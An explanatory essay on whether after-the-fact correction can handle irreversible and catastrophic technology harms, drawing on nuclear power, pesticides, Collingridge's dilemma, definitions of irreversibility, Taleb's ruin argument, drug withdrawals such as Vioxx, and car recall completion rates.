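# Whether after-the-fact correction works for irreversible and catastrophic technology harms

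## What does correcting harms after the fact assume?

Permissionless innovation is the policy of allowing new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that inventors should generally not need approval from public officials before they develop and release something new. Under this policy, experiments go ahead, and "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later." Thierer still accepts regulation, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He also accepts precaution in some cases, including for certain catastrophic harms. The main objection to the policy is that, for some harms, correction may come too late.

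The rival policy is the precautionary principle, a family of rules for restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. *Precautions & nature*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, counts at least twenty incompatible definitions. The weakest hold only that a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for failing to protect people, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong ones put the burden of proof on the innovator. Regulation's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), a magazine article on regulatory policy, sums up the idea as avoiding any step that creates a risk of harm until clear evidence establishes its safety. When Thierer attacks the principle, he means the strong versions, so someone who holds only a weak one could agree with him about most new products.

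Lawyers and economists classify controls on technology by when they take effect. Ex ante controls, such as licences, safety tests and outright bans, apply before any harm has occurred. Ex post controls apply afterwards, as when an injured customer sues, a manufacturer recalls a faulty batch, a regulator withdraws a drug or bans a previously legal substance, or someone cleans up a spill. Thierer also puts considerable trust in adaptation, in which people change their habits and norms until the new technology no longer troubles them much. Governments use both kinds of control and shift between them. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how US officials left the use of chemicals largely alone until experience provided evidence of serious risk, and only later turned to testing new chemicals before they reached the market.

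### The attraction of trial and error

Much of the thinking behind permissionless innovation goes back to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* compares two ways of coping with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means learning from errors how to recover, ideally in better shape than before. Wildavsky grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thinks resilience usually works better.

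Wildavsky had set out much of this reasoning on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, he denies that the accident had refuted his earlier warnings against trying to eliminate risk. He argues that people learn by making mistakes and fixing them. Scientists reject hypotheses, voters throw out bad governments, and engineers get the bugs out of first models, which are rarely reliable. A rule of "trial without error" would stop people from trying anything without a guarantee against harm. Since nobody knows in advance how a new thing will turn out, nobody could do anything new. He thinks the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

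The argument is also that the rule would leave people less safe. Existing technologies do harm too, and when people run fewer trials they have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more of the old errors stay uncorrected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* cites Wildavsky's example of jogging, which is risky but tends to lower people's overall health risks. Precautions can also backfire. Wildavsky and Nichols warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a reactor's separate safety systems may interfere with one another, so adding more of them often fails to make the plant safer.

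All of this seems right for some trials. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes resilience as what happens when very large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown and some of them are harmed. Everyone else learns from what happened to them. That depends on each foray being small and leaving other people unharmed to learn from it.

### The five steps of correction

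Correcting a harm after the fact assumes that somebody can notice it, trace it to its cause, decide to act, reach every copy or user of the product, and repair the damage. With a faulty kettle switch, all five steps are easy. Owners get burned and complain. The maker takes the returned kettles apart, finds the bad switch and announces a recall. It uses serial numbers to identify which kettles contain the part and refunds their owners, and most of the burns heal.

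A real case from American orchards took longer to correct and ended about as well. Farmers began spraying fruit trees with arsenic-based insecticides in the late nineteenth century, and Morone and Woodhouse describe how beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Orchardists were sceptical at first, but they listened because they needed bees to pollinate their crops. To trace the cause, entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until after blossom, and growers quickly complied. The losses were easy to repair because beekeepers can build up new colonies from surviving ones. Even so, the whole process took about two decades.

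The same sprays also damaged the soil, and in this case the sequence failed. Farmers suspected almost at once that arsenic might harm it, and a few early tests supported them, but more reassuring tests got wider publicity, and the sprays visibly raised the harvest. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and growers struggled to keep newly planted trees alive. In parts of the Mississippi Valley, arsenic from old spraying was still stunting rice crops in the 1980s.

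The two cases differ in whether the harm meets the assumptions behind correction. People must be able to observe a harm, and soon enough to trace it to its cause. Dead bees under a sprayed tree meet this condition, but persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate. The number of chemicals in use also makes harms harder to observe. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote, Americans were using more than sixty thousand commercially, far too many for anyone to watch closely.

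Deciding takes time, so the third step requires the harm to develop more slowly than the response. The response time, which runs from the start of the harm until action against it takes effect, varies widely. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes. When workers at the Texas plant that made it developed severe nervous disorders and the press took up the story, the agency quickly reversed itself. Half a century earlier, federal chemists had spent about ten years trying to persuade fruit growers to limit arsenic residues, with little success. The growers had a strong lobby, and the residues made few people visibly ill.

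The fourth step requires limits on both where the technology spreads and how much harm it does. A recall works when somebody knows where the copies are and they stay put. A trial that exposes a whole population leaves no unharmed group to learn from the harm and correct it. The fifth step, repair, requires damage that people can undo at a tolerable cost. Some polluted aquifers take centuries to regenerate, and an extinct species does not come back.

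Institutions can miss a step in correcting a harm even when the harm meets all these conditions. Morone and Woodhouse imagine a Californian utility finding a design flaw in a ten-year-old reactor. Ideally, the utility reports the flaw, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission devises a fix and orders it for every similar plant. In practice, the commission received thousands of reports of minor mishaps and flaws each year. One report, from the Davis-Besse plant, described a problem much like the one that later set off the Three Mile Island accident, but it was lost among the others. Builders had also partly customised each reactor to its site, so lessons from one did not transfer easily to others. And many in the industry hesitated to propose safety improvements because they feared that opponents would cite them as proof that existing reactors were unsafe, and that regulators would then order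 expensive refits.

Morone and Woodhouse found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected. Long delays slowed learning but did not prevent it, and the average American consumer probably had less to fear from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s. They still thought trial and error was of limited use for chemicals as a whole.

### Errors too large to learn from

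The objection that some trials are too dangerous to learn from took shape in the debate over nuclear power, and one early statement of it came from a supporter of the technology. Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, observes that engineers normally make machines safe by building them, watching them fail and building better ones. He rules this out for reactors because the consequences would reach too far. Every country is too small for such an experiment, and eventually perhaps the globe is too. Engineers can test parts such as pressure vessels and control rods separately, and add backup systems until the calculated chance of disaster falls below any chosen number. But they cannot bring it to zero or check the small remaining risk against experience. Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality" for this condition, and thought it explained why the public debate on reactor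 safety never reached a conclusion. He wanted countries to compare the remaining risk with the risks of other energy sources on the same scale, and did not conclude that they should give up reactors.

In 1980 the philosopher Robert Goodin, also writing about nuclear power, argued that trial and error is suitable only where the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. A severe reactor accident would not be a small error, and a cancer that appears many years after a dose of radiation is hard to recognise and correct quickly.

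Wildavsky's 1979 letter predates Goodin's article but responds to the same line of thought. He first asks what nuclear power is more dangerous than, since every source of energy has hazards and expensive alternatives hurt the poor most. He also argues that this kind of caution counts the same thing twice. Anyone who assesses a risk properly has already multiplied the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, so someone who then adds "let's be conservative" is smuggling in the answer they wanted. He recommends that a country use several sources of energy so that it can respond when one fails, and says he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

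These replies are stronger against a demand for guarantees than against Goodin's conditions. Goodin describes which mistakes a society can safely learn from, and does not require proof that nothing will go wrong. Wildavsky comes close to agreeing when he says that planners should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest to resilience. The double-counting argument also needs trustworthy probabilities, which Häfele thought experience could never supply for the worst accidents. Wildavsky admits in passing that where experience is unsafe, only theory is left. So the disagreement is only about which technologies belong among the most dangerous, and how far to believe a calculation that nobody can test.

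Nuclear power's later record supports Wildavsky more than Häfele's argument might suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts projected radiation deaths at zero for Three Mile Island and roughly zero for the 2011 Fukushima accident, although the evacuation around Fukushima led to about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will, by the article's figures, cause some 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. Coal-fired power stations in the United States alone caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010.

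But nobody ran nuclear power purely by trial and error. The article attributes the record to precautions taken from the start, including several layers of backup equipment, strict training, and a fairly small number of plants run by competent people. These precautions stopped most failures while they were still minor, and operators could then learn from them. Morone and Woodhouse found a similar mixture of precaution and learning when they looked at toxic chemicals, gene-splicing research and threats to the atmosphere as well as reactors. Learning from error was one of five strategies they identified, alongside barriers against the worst outcomes, deliberate caution, advance testing and setting priorities. They also acknowledged that ecosystems had so far proved more resilient than anyone could reasonably have expected.

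### Collingridge's dilemma

If some harms are too large to learn from, they have to be prevented early, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why that is hard. While a technology is young, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In his example, governments could easily have altered the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

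Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, which requires that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does only small damage, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. The definition includes all of Goodin's conditions, but as criteria for choosing a technology. Genus and Stirling list related advice from Collingridge, including keeping several technical options open and preferring systems whose performance suffers little from error. A system of many small units also leaves more room to change course than a few huge plants that depend on specialised infrastructure. Wildavsky favoured similar variety for much the same reason.

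Corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge knew, and Croy objects that nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor the air for exhaust fumes, so they could not have estimated what monitoring would cost or save. If Collingridge is right that early prediction is hopeless, his own advice gives a developer little help in choosing between two designs. Croy would accept a weaker policy of keeping some easily corrected options among the alternatives under development and relying on them less as knowledge improves. This criticism of Collingridge's method seems fair, but it does less to weaken the dilemma itself. Croy softens the dilemma by pointing out that many technologies are only partly new, so people can predict some of their effects.

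Experience since 1980 supports Croy on that point. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the dilemma as real but not disabling, and finds that governments have done best when a new technology does harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants whose path through air and water scientists already understand. They have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and broad capabilities that are hard to define. Even in the easier cases they usually acted late, as when countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Control did catch up, but the article counts this as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change.

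## What makes a harm irreversible?

A harm is irreversible if nobody can carry out repair, the last of the five steps of correction. Taken literally, "irreversible" describes every loss, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Starting an oil project five years late also causes an irreversible loss, because nobody can use the oil when they otherwise would have. Identifying the harms that deserve special caution therefore requires a narrower definition, which has to specify what people would be trying to restore, how long they could wait and how much they would pay.

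*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 scientific articles in which one of the two concepts played a substantial part. About three-quarters gave no definition of the concept, while more than a quarter warned against some outcome or conveyed urgency.

### Lost flexibility and unique losses

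Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have two separate concerns. One is lost flexibility. He borrows an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which the authorities must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. If they keep the forest, they can still allow logging later, when they know more about what the forest is worth. If they clear it, they lose the chance to act on what they learn, which makes the decision irreversible in this sense. Ordinary losses can also be irreversible in this sense, such as the money a firm spends on an advertising campaign and can't get back if it changes its mind.

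Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act. Capital spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered either, so Sunstein warns that acting and waiting often both cause irreversible losses, and that officials have to compare how likely and how large those losses are. For climate change, he judges that the losses from warming justify the investment.

The other concern is the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose more than the option of seeing one. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable with money because people value them in a different way, so money would not replace them. He does not mean that they are infinitely valuable, since even parents decline some precautions that would protect their children. This conception therefore doesn't determine how much an official should spend on protecting tigers, but it explains why paying compensation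 afterwards may not make up for their loss.

In *Irreversible loss*, the political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2022) also lists keeping options open as a reason to avoid some irreversible losses. He adds that people have reason to care whether certain goods outlast them, and that they may owe it to later generations to preserve some of those goods.

American courts face this question whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity before the trial is over. The plaintiff must show a likelihood of "irreparable harm". In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) argues that some harms qualify because they are irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state of affairs, that what they can do is not enough, or that outsiders can't tell whether it is enough. He extends the idea from the environment to free speech, privacy, and race and sex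 discrimination. If a website publishes someone's medical records, for example, readers will still know what was in them even if a court awards damages.

Some appeals courts used to presume that any environmental harm was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 but said that money can seldom remedy environmental injuries. Sunstein finds the Court's view of environmental injury too simple but thinks the Court was right to weigh the harms on both sides. Even the lower courts had made an exception when an injunction would itself do irreparable harm, for instance by closing a logging road that foresters needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread.

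### Degrees of reversibility

Some critics think the word "irreversible" itself causes problems. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson separates its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and asks whether each one only describes a change or also judges it. A physicist who calls the cooling of a cup of tea irreversible is only describing it, while a doctor who tells a patient that their blindness is irreversible is also giving bad news. Citing Manson, Buhr and colleagues conclude that in environmental research the word usually condemns a change as well as describing it.

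This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that a harm is unacceptable just because it is irreversible. Sunstein concedes a similar point, noting that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but nobody wants special precautions against it.

The economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also complains of poor definitions, and defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with full irreversibility as the end point. How reversible a change is depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else can replace what people lost.

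Definitions also differ on how long recovery must take for a harm to count as irreversible. In its fifth assessment, the UN's climate panel called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the change had taken. By that test, if a spill ruins a lake in a day and the lake takes five years to recover, the damage seems to be irreversible. In its sixth assessment, the panel instead compared recovery with "the time scale of interest", so the answer depends on whose time scale is used. Buhr and colleagues found influential climate papers that distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A glacier may re-form over geological time, but species that died out without it would still be extinct.

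Whether a repair is affordable also depends on who would pay for it. Foresters can often restore a lost forest, but sometimes nobody will pay for the work. In those cases, "irreversible" means that someone has decided not to pay. A rich country can rebuild eroded farmland that a poor village would have to abandon.

Repair can also be partial, and people may disagree about whether it is complete. Verbruggen observes that this depends on whether they want the same thing back or only something that does the same job. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as the wild river it replaced, but someone who valued the river's history would not consider it a substitute.

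Lastly, compensation may go to the wrong people. If a developer drains a wetland and creates another fifty miles away, the total area of wetland is unchanged, but the people who fished in the old one lose their catch. After a fatal accident, a court can pay the relatives but not the person who died. Adding up losses and payments across a whole society can make correction look more complete than it was for the victims. Verbruggen likewise thinks cost-benefit analysis works for simpler decisions but falters when the trade-offs are not about money.

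### How harms become permanent

The severity of a loss is not enough to show that it is irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, holds that anyone who claims a loss is permanent must explain why realistic ways to restore what was lost would remain unavailable. Several explanations are possible, and some leave more hope of recovery than others.

Death and extinction destroy what people would need to rebuild. North America had perhaps three billion passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. Hunters and loggers wiped them out, and the last one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Some biologists now hope to recreate extinct species from preserved DNA, but a pigeon edited to resemble the passenger pigeon would at best fill the same ecological role.

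A long-lived pollutant can keep causing harm after people stop releasing it. The Chernobyl accident scattered caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity in about thirty years, and smaller amounts of plutonium-239, which takes about 24,000 years. People can wait for the caesium to decay, but not the plutonium. Greenhouse gases are a less extreme case, but some stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and cutting emissions does not remove what is already there.

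Harm caused by living things can grow without further human action because they reproduce. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million or more of them. A few people could have undone the mistake in the first week, but nobody knows how to now. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria also multiply, and in *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) applies his two conceptions of irreversibility to the overuse of antibiotics.

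Information spreads even more easily because copying it takes almost no effort. In May 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed put the plans for a 3D-printed pistol online. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days, before the US State Department told the group to take them down. The group complied, but that didn't remove the copies people already had, and the same would be true of an AI model that anyone can download. People can't return to the situation in which hardly anyone had the plans, even though nobody destroyed anything.

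People could change their habits and institutions, but mostly don't. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked the following year, and it took some forty years for the share to halve. Smokers were addicted, and a large industry had money at stake. Officials can be similarly reluctant to undo public works. Sunstein describes a 1989 ruling in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, held that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have only just started. A late environmental study may therefore change nothing, even if the project could still be demolished.

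These harms differ in how far they can be corrected later. New laws and taxes can weaken a habit, and a new clean-up method might deal with some pollutants. It is therefore reasonable to expect better technology to repair some of today's damage, but there is little reason to expect it to retrieve files that thousands of people already hold, and no reason to expect it to bring back the dead.

### Irreversible and catastrophic

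A harm can be irreversible, catastrophic (very large in scale), both, or neither. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate grounds for extra precaution. A broken window is neither irreversible nor catastrophic, since a glazier can replace it. A single death is irreversible, but it is not a catastrophe for society.

The 2008 financial crash was catastrophic but, for most economies, largely reversible. Unemployment in the United States reached 10 per cent in October 2009 and took six years to fall back to 5 per cent. Some people who lost their homes or businesses never recovered, so a society can recover from a catastrophe that permanently harms some of its members. Human extinction would be catastrophic and irreversible, and would leave nobody to compensate.

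Because catastrophe and irreversibility are separate properties, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the risk of a permanent catastrophe into the chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that, if it does, it leads to a permanent end. If the first is 10 per cent and the second is 20 per cent, the risk by this route is 2 per cent. According to the paper, the second number can mislead on its own. Suppose two out of ten possible catastrophes would be permanent, and a new safety measure prevents five of the recoverable ones. The permanent share rises from two in ten to two in five, although the world has become safer. The paper also counts permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe first, which need a separate calculation.

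Societies often accept irreversible harms that are bounded. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and hardly anyone proposes banning cars. Most of the people who run the risk also benefit from travel, though the trade-off is worse for pedestrians. Crashes are mostly independent, so no single one can account for much of the yearly total. The deaths can't be undone, but society survives and can study the crashes, add seat belts, and reconsider which risks it accepts.

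That stops being true when a harm is both irreversible and large enough to affect the whole society. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this "ruin", after the gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms that do not spread, but make three arguments against using it for ruin.

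Small risks of ruin add up over repeated gambles, even when each gamble seems reasonable judged separately. If each gamble carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n gambles is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of one in 10,000 per gamble, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent after 10,000 gambles and more than 99 per cent after 50,000.

They also argue that losing everything is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because a partial loss leaves something to recover from, while a total loss leaves no future. Finally, they argue that proof of ruin comes too late to use. Before 2008, financial data going back to the 1980s showed a stable system and misled the people who relied on it, but they could at least learn from the crash afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that proof would come too late in an existential catastrophe from AI, one that would end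 humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no benefit could justify any real chance of it. This seems too strong, because if acting and not acting both carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and the method can't choose between them. The arithmetic of repeated gambles also depends on the risk not shrinking. If people learned enough to halve it each time, starting from one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000. But the objection to relying on later correction holds even if the harm is finite, because ruin removes the people who would have done the correcting.

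Much then depends on which technologies can cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops and want severe limits on them. They regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially since the 1990s without causing ruin, but Taleb and colleagues hold that a clean record is no evidence about the risk of ruin. Their classification is therefore hard to test against experience, as Häfele found with the worst reactor accidents.

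## How quickly do recalls and drug withdrawals work?

Prescription drugs and cars are among the easiest products to correct after people have bought them. Each has a known maker and a regulator that collects reports of harm. Doctors and pharmacists can stop supplying a drug, and governments keep registers of who owns which car. If correction is slow for drugs and cars, it is unlikely to be faster for products that nobody registers or monitors.

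### Drug withdrawals

The most comprehensive study of drug withdrawals is *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). The three Oxford researchers searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals for prescription drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected side effects. For each of the 462 drugs they found, they looked up when it went on sale, when someone first reported the reaction in print, and when the first country withdrew it. Nearly all the withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013. The table gives the median delays, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets.

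| Delay | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| From first reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| From launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Newer drugs appear to have been withdrawn much faster, partly because the list couldn't include slow withdrawals that hadn't happened yet. A drug launched in 1955 could enter the list after fifty years on the market, while one launched in 2005 could enter it only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. The delay between first report and withdrawal offers some better evidence of progress. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. However, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent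 reduction in this delay among drugs launched after 1960, and they attribute most of the overall gain to earlier reporting.

The decision takes so long partly because the evidence is often poor. For 71 per cent of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. These can show that a patient took a drug and then fell ill, but rarely that the drug caused the illness. Regulators can wait for a proper study while more patients take the drug, or act on weak evidence and risk removing a useful treatment. They have come to rely less on case reports, which were the best evidence for only 35 per cent of withdrawn drugs launched since 2000, though that is a small sample (nine of 26 drugs).

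A drug withdrawn in one country often stays on sale in others. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else, since the researchers had no data on where each drug was approved, and in other cases a single regulator may have been too cautious. But some of the differences are hard to justify. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could cause fatal liver failure, was withdrawn in Britain in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. African countries withdrew fewer drugs than countries on any other continent, and many of them lacked adequate systems for monitoring side effects.

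Even regulators in neighbouring countries with similar institutions disagree about measures short of withdrawal, such as warnings. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2013. Of the 53 new drugs that at least one regulator warned about or withdrew, all four acted on only 17.

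Regulators withdraw drugs only as a last resort and more often change the advice on how to use them. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. HealthDay (2017) reports that over a median follow-up of 11.7 years there were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 other safety notices. These actions affected 32 per cent of the drugs, and the first action on each affected drug came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

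Whether the FDA has become faster since then depends on which drugs one counts. In 2007 Congress gave the agency more power to order safety studies and label changes. According to the health-policy journal AJMC, the law made no clear difference overall to how long drugs went before their first safety action. But among the 91 drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers caution that other changes over the period may explain the fall.

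Faster approval leaves more safety problems to be found and corrected after a drug is on the market. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect signs that they worked. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years, though only two left the market for safety reasons. When the FDA had required a company to analyse safety in its follow-up studies, 12 out of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 out of 39 when it had not. The agency may have required those analyses because it was already worried about those drugs. Some of the other drugs may also do similar harm that nobody has looked hard enough to find.

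### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which the American company Merck began selling in 1999, is the best-known case of a slow withdrawal. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), given to a Senate committee, describes the next five years. Graham was an FDA scientist who had studied the drug and had fallen out with senior colleagues over it, so his account is partisan, but most of its dates concern published studies.

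The first warning came before Vioxx was approved, when one of Merck's trials found nearly seven times as many heart attacks among patients on a low dose. In November 2000 a larger Merck trial called VIGOR found a fivefold increase among patients on a high dose. VIGOR compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, and Merck argued that naproxen was preventing heart attacks rather than Vioxx causing them. In 2002 one study of patient records found that high-dose Vioxx doubled the risk, and another found that naproxen had no protective effect. The FDA added information about heart attacks to the label that year, but outside the "Warnings" section. Graham says the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

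Graham's study, which took nearly three years, reached the same conclusion about high doses in August 2004. Managers pressed Graham to soften it. That month the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis, and at a meeting on 22 September one manager called Graham's study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew the drug. According to PBS, another of the company's trials had shown that Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. This trial compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result.

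Nearly four years had passed since VIGOR. Graham's study estimated that Vioxx had caused almost 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, a figure Graham considered very conservative. Applying the risks from Merck's own trials to everyone who took the drug gave a higher estimate of 88,000 to 139,000, and Graham thought that 30 to 40 per cent of those people had probably died. The higher estimate assumes that ordinary patients ran the same extra risk as trial patients. If it is right, Vioxx caused an average of 1,400 to 2,200 heart attacks or sudden deaths for each month it was on the market.

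A harm of this size could stay hidden because heart attacks are common. About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, so even by Graham's higher estimates, a doctor with 200 patients on the drug would have seen about one extra heart attack, among many that would have happened anyway. Liver failure is much rarer, so a few cases among the users of one drug attract attention. This may partly explain why liver damage is the most common reason for withdrawal in Onakpoya and colleagues' list.

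Graham also blamed the way the FDA made decisions. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so a withdrawal meant admitting a mistake. The FDA also treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 per cent certainty that it was not. Requiring that much certainty protects patients before approval, when the company has to prove that the drug works, but after approval it can keep a harmful drug on sale until the harm is proven. Thierer and supporters of strong precaution disagree over this same burden of proof, and in this case waiting for proof may have led to tens of thousands of deaths.

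Merck could at least carry out the fourth step, reaching every user, easily. Patients soon run out of pills and have to get more from a pharmacist, so a drug largely disappears once its maker stops selling it. Merck could not carry out the fifth step for patients who had already died.

### Testing before sale

Nearly all approved drugs stay on the market. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a withdrawal rate of less than 2 per cent for drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. The Canadian study *How safe are new drugs?* counts 22 withdrawals among 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, or 4.2 per cent, and 19 of the withdrawals were for safety reasons. A defender of permissionless innovation could fairly say that disasters like Vioxx are rare and that doctors and regulators eventually catch them.

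Few industries require as much permission as medicine. A company needs approval to test a new drug on people and again to sell it, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, some because the trials reveal harm. The low withdrawal rate is therefore a result of both testing and correction, so it is weak evidence of how well correction would work if companies could sell drugs without approval.

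Some evidence comes from two drug disasters that predate the modern rules. In 1937 an American firm dissolved a drug called sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze, and about 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before sale. Between 1957 and 1961 the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data, and the country had fewer than twenty known cases. Congress tightened the rules again in 1962.

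Wildavsky would recognise this as learning from error, and it was. What legislators learned, though, was to rely less on finding errors after sale.

Tests before sale can't find every harm. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, explains that rare or slow harms may appear only when more people take a drug for longer. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is less than a one in ten chance that even one patient will die from it in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people. Larger and longer trials would find more harms, but they would also delay patients' access to useful drugs.

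The withdrawal figures also leave out harms that nobody has traced to a drug. Doctors report only some of the reactions they see, because they are unsure of the cause, don't know how to report them, or forget. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, which covers 1997 to 2019, found that the first published report of such a reaction came a median of 7.5 years after approval. In ten cases, a revised warning followed in the same year or the next. For these reactions, noticing the harm took much longer than deciding what to do about it, whereas with Vioxx the decision took longer.

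### Car recalls

The hardest step in a car recall is often reaching the cars. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must repair it for free and must write to every registered owner within 60 days of telling the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA calculates in *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) that carmakers eventually repaired 65.8 per cent of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. For cars up to three years old, the figure is around 87 per cent.

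Older cars are repaired less often because carmakers lose track of them. Their owners sell them, move house and stop taking them to the dealers who carry out recall repairs. In some older recalls, up to 30 per cent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. A pilot project that sent people door to door found that nearly half the registration details were wrong, mostly because the owner had moved or sold the car. NHTSA can't force anyone to have a car repaired, and the federal ban on selling cars with unrepaired defects covers only new ones.

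Carrier Management (2025) reported that the vehicle-history company CARFAX had counted 58.1 million vehicles with at least one outstanding recall, up 16 per cent in two years. These vehicles are not all equally dangerous, and an incomplete recall can look worse than it is because some of the unrepaired cars are in scrapyards or abroad.

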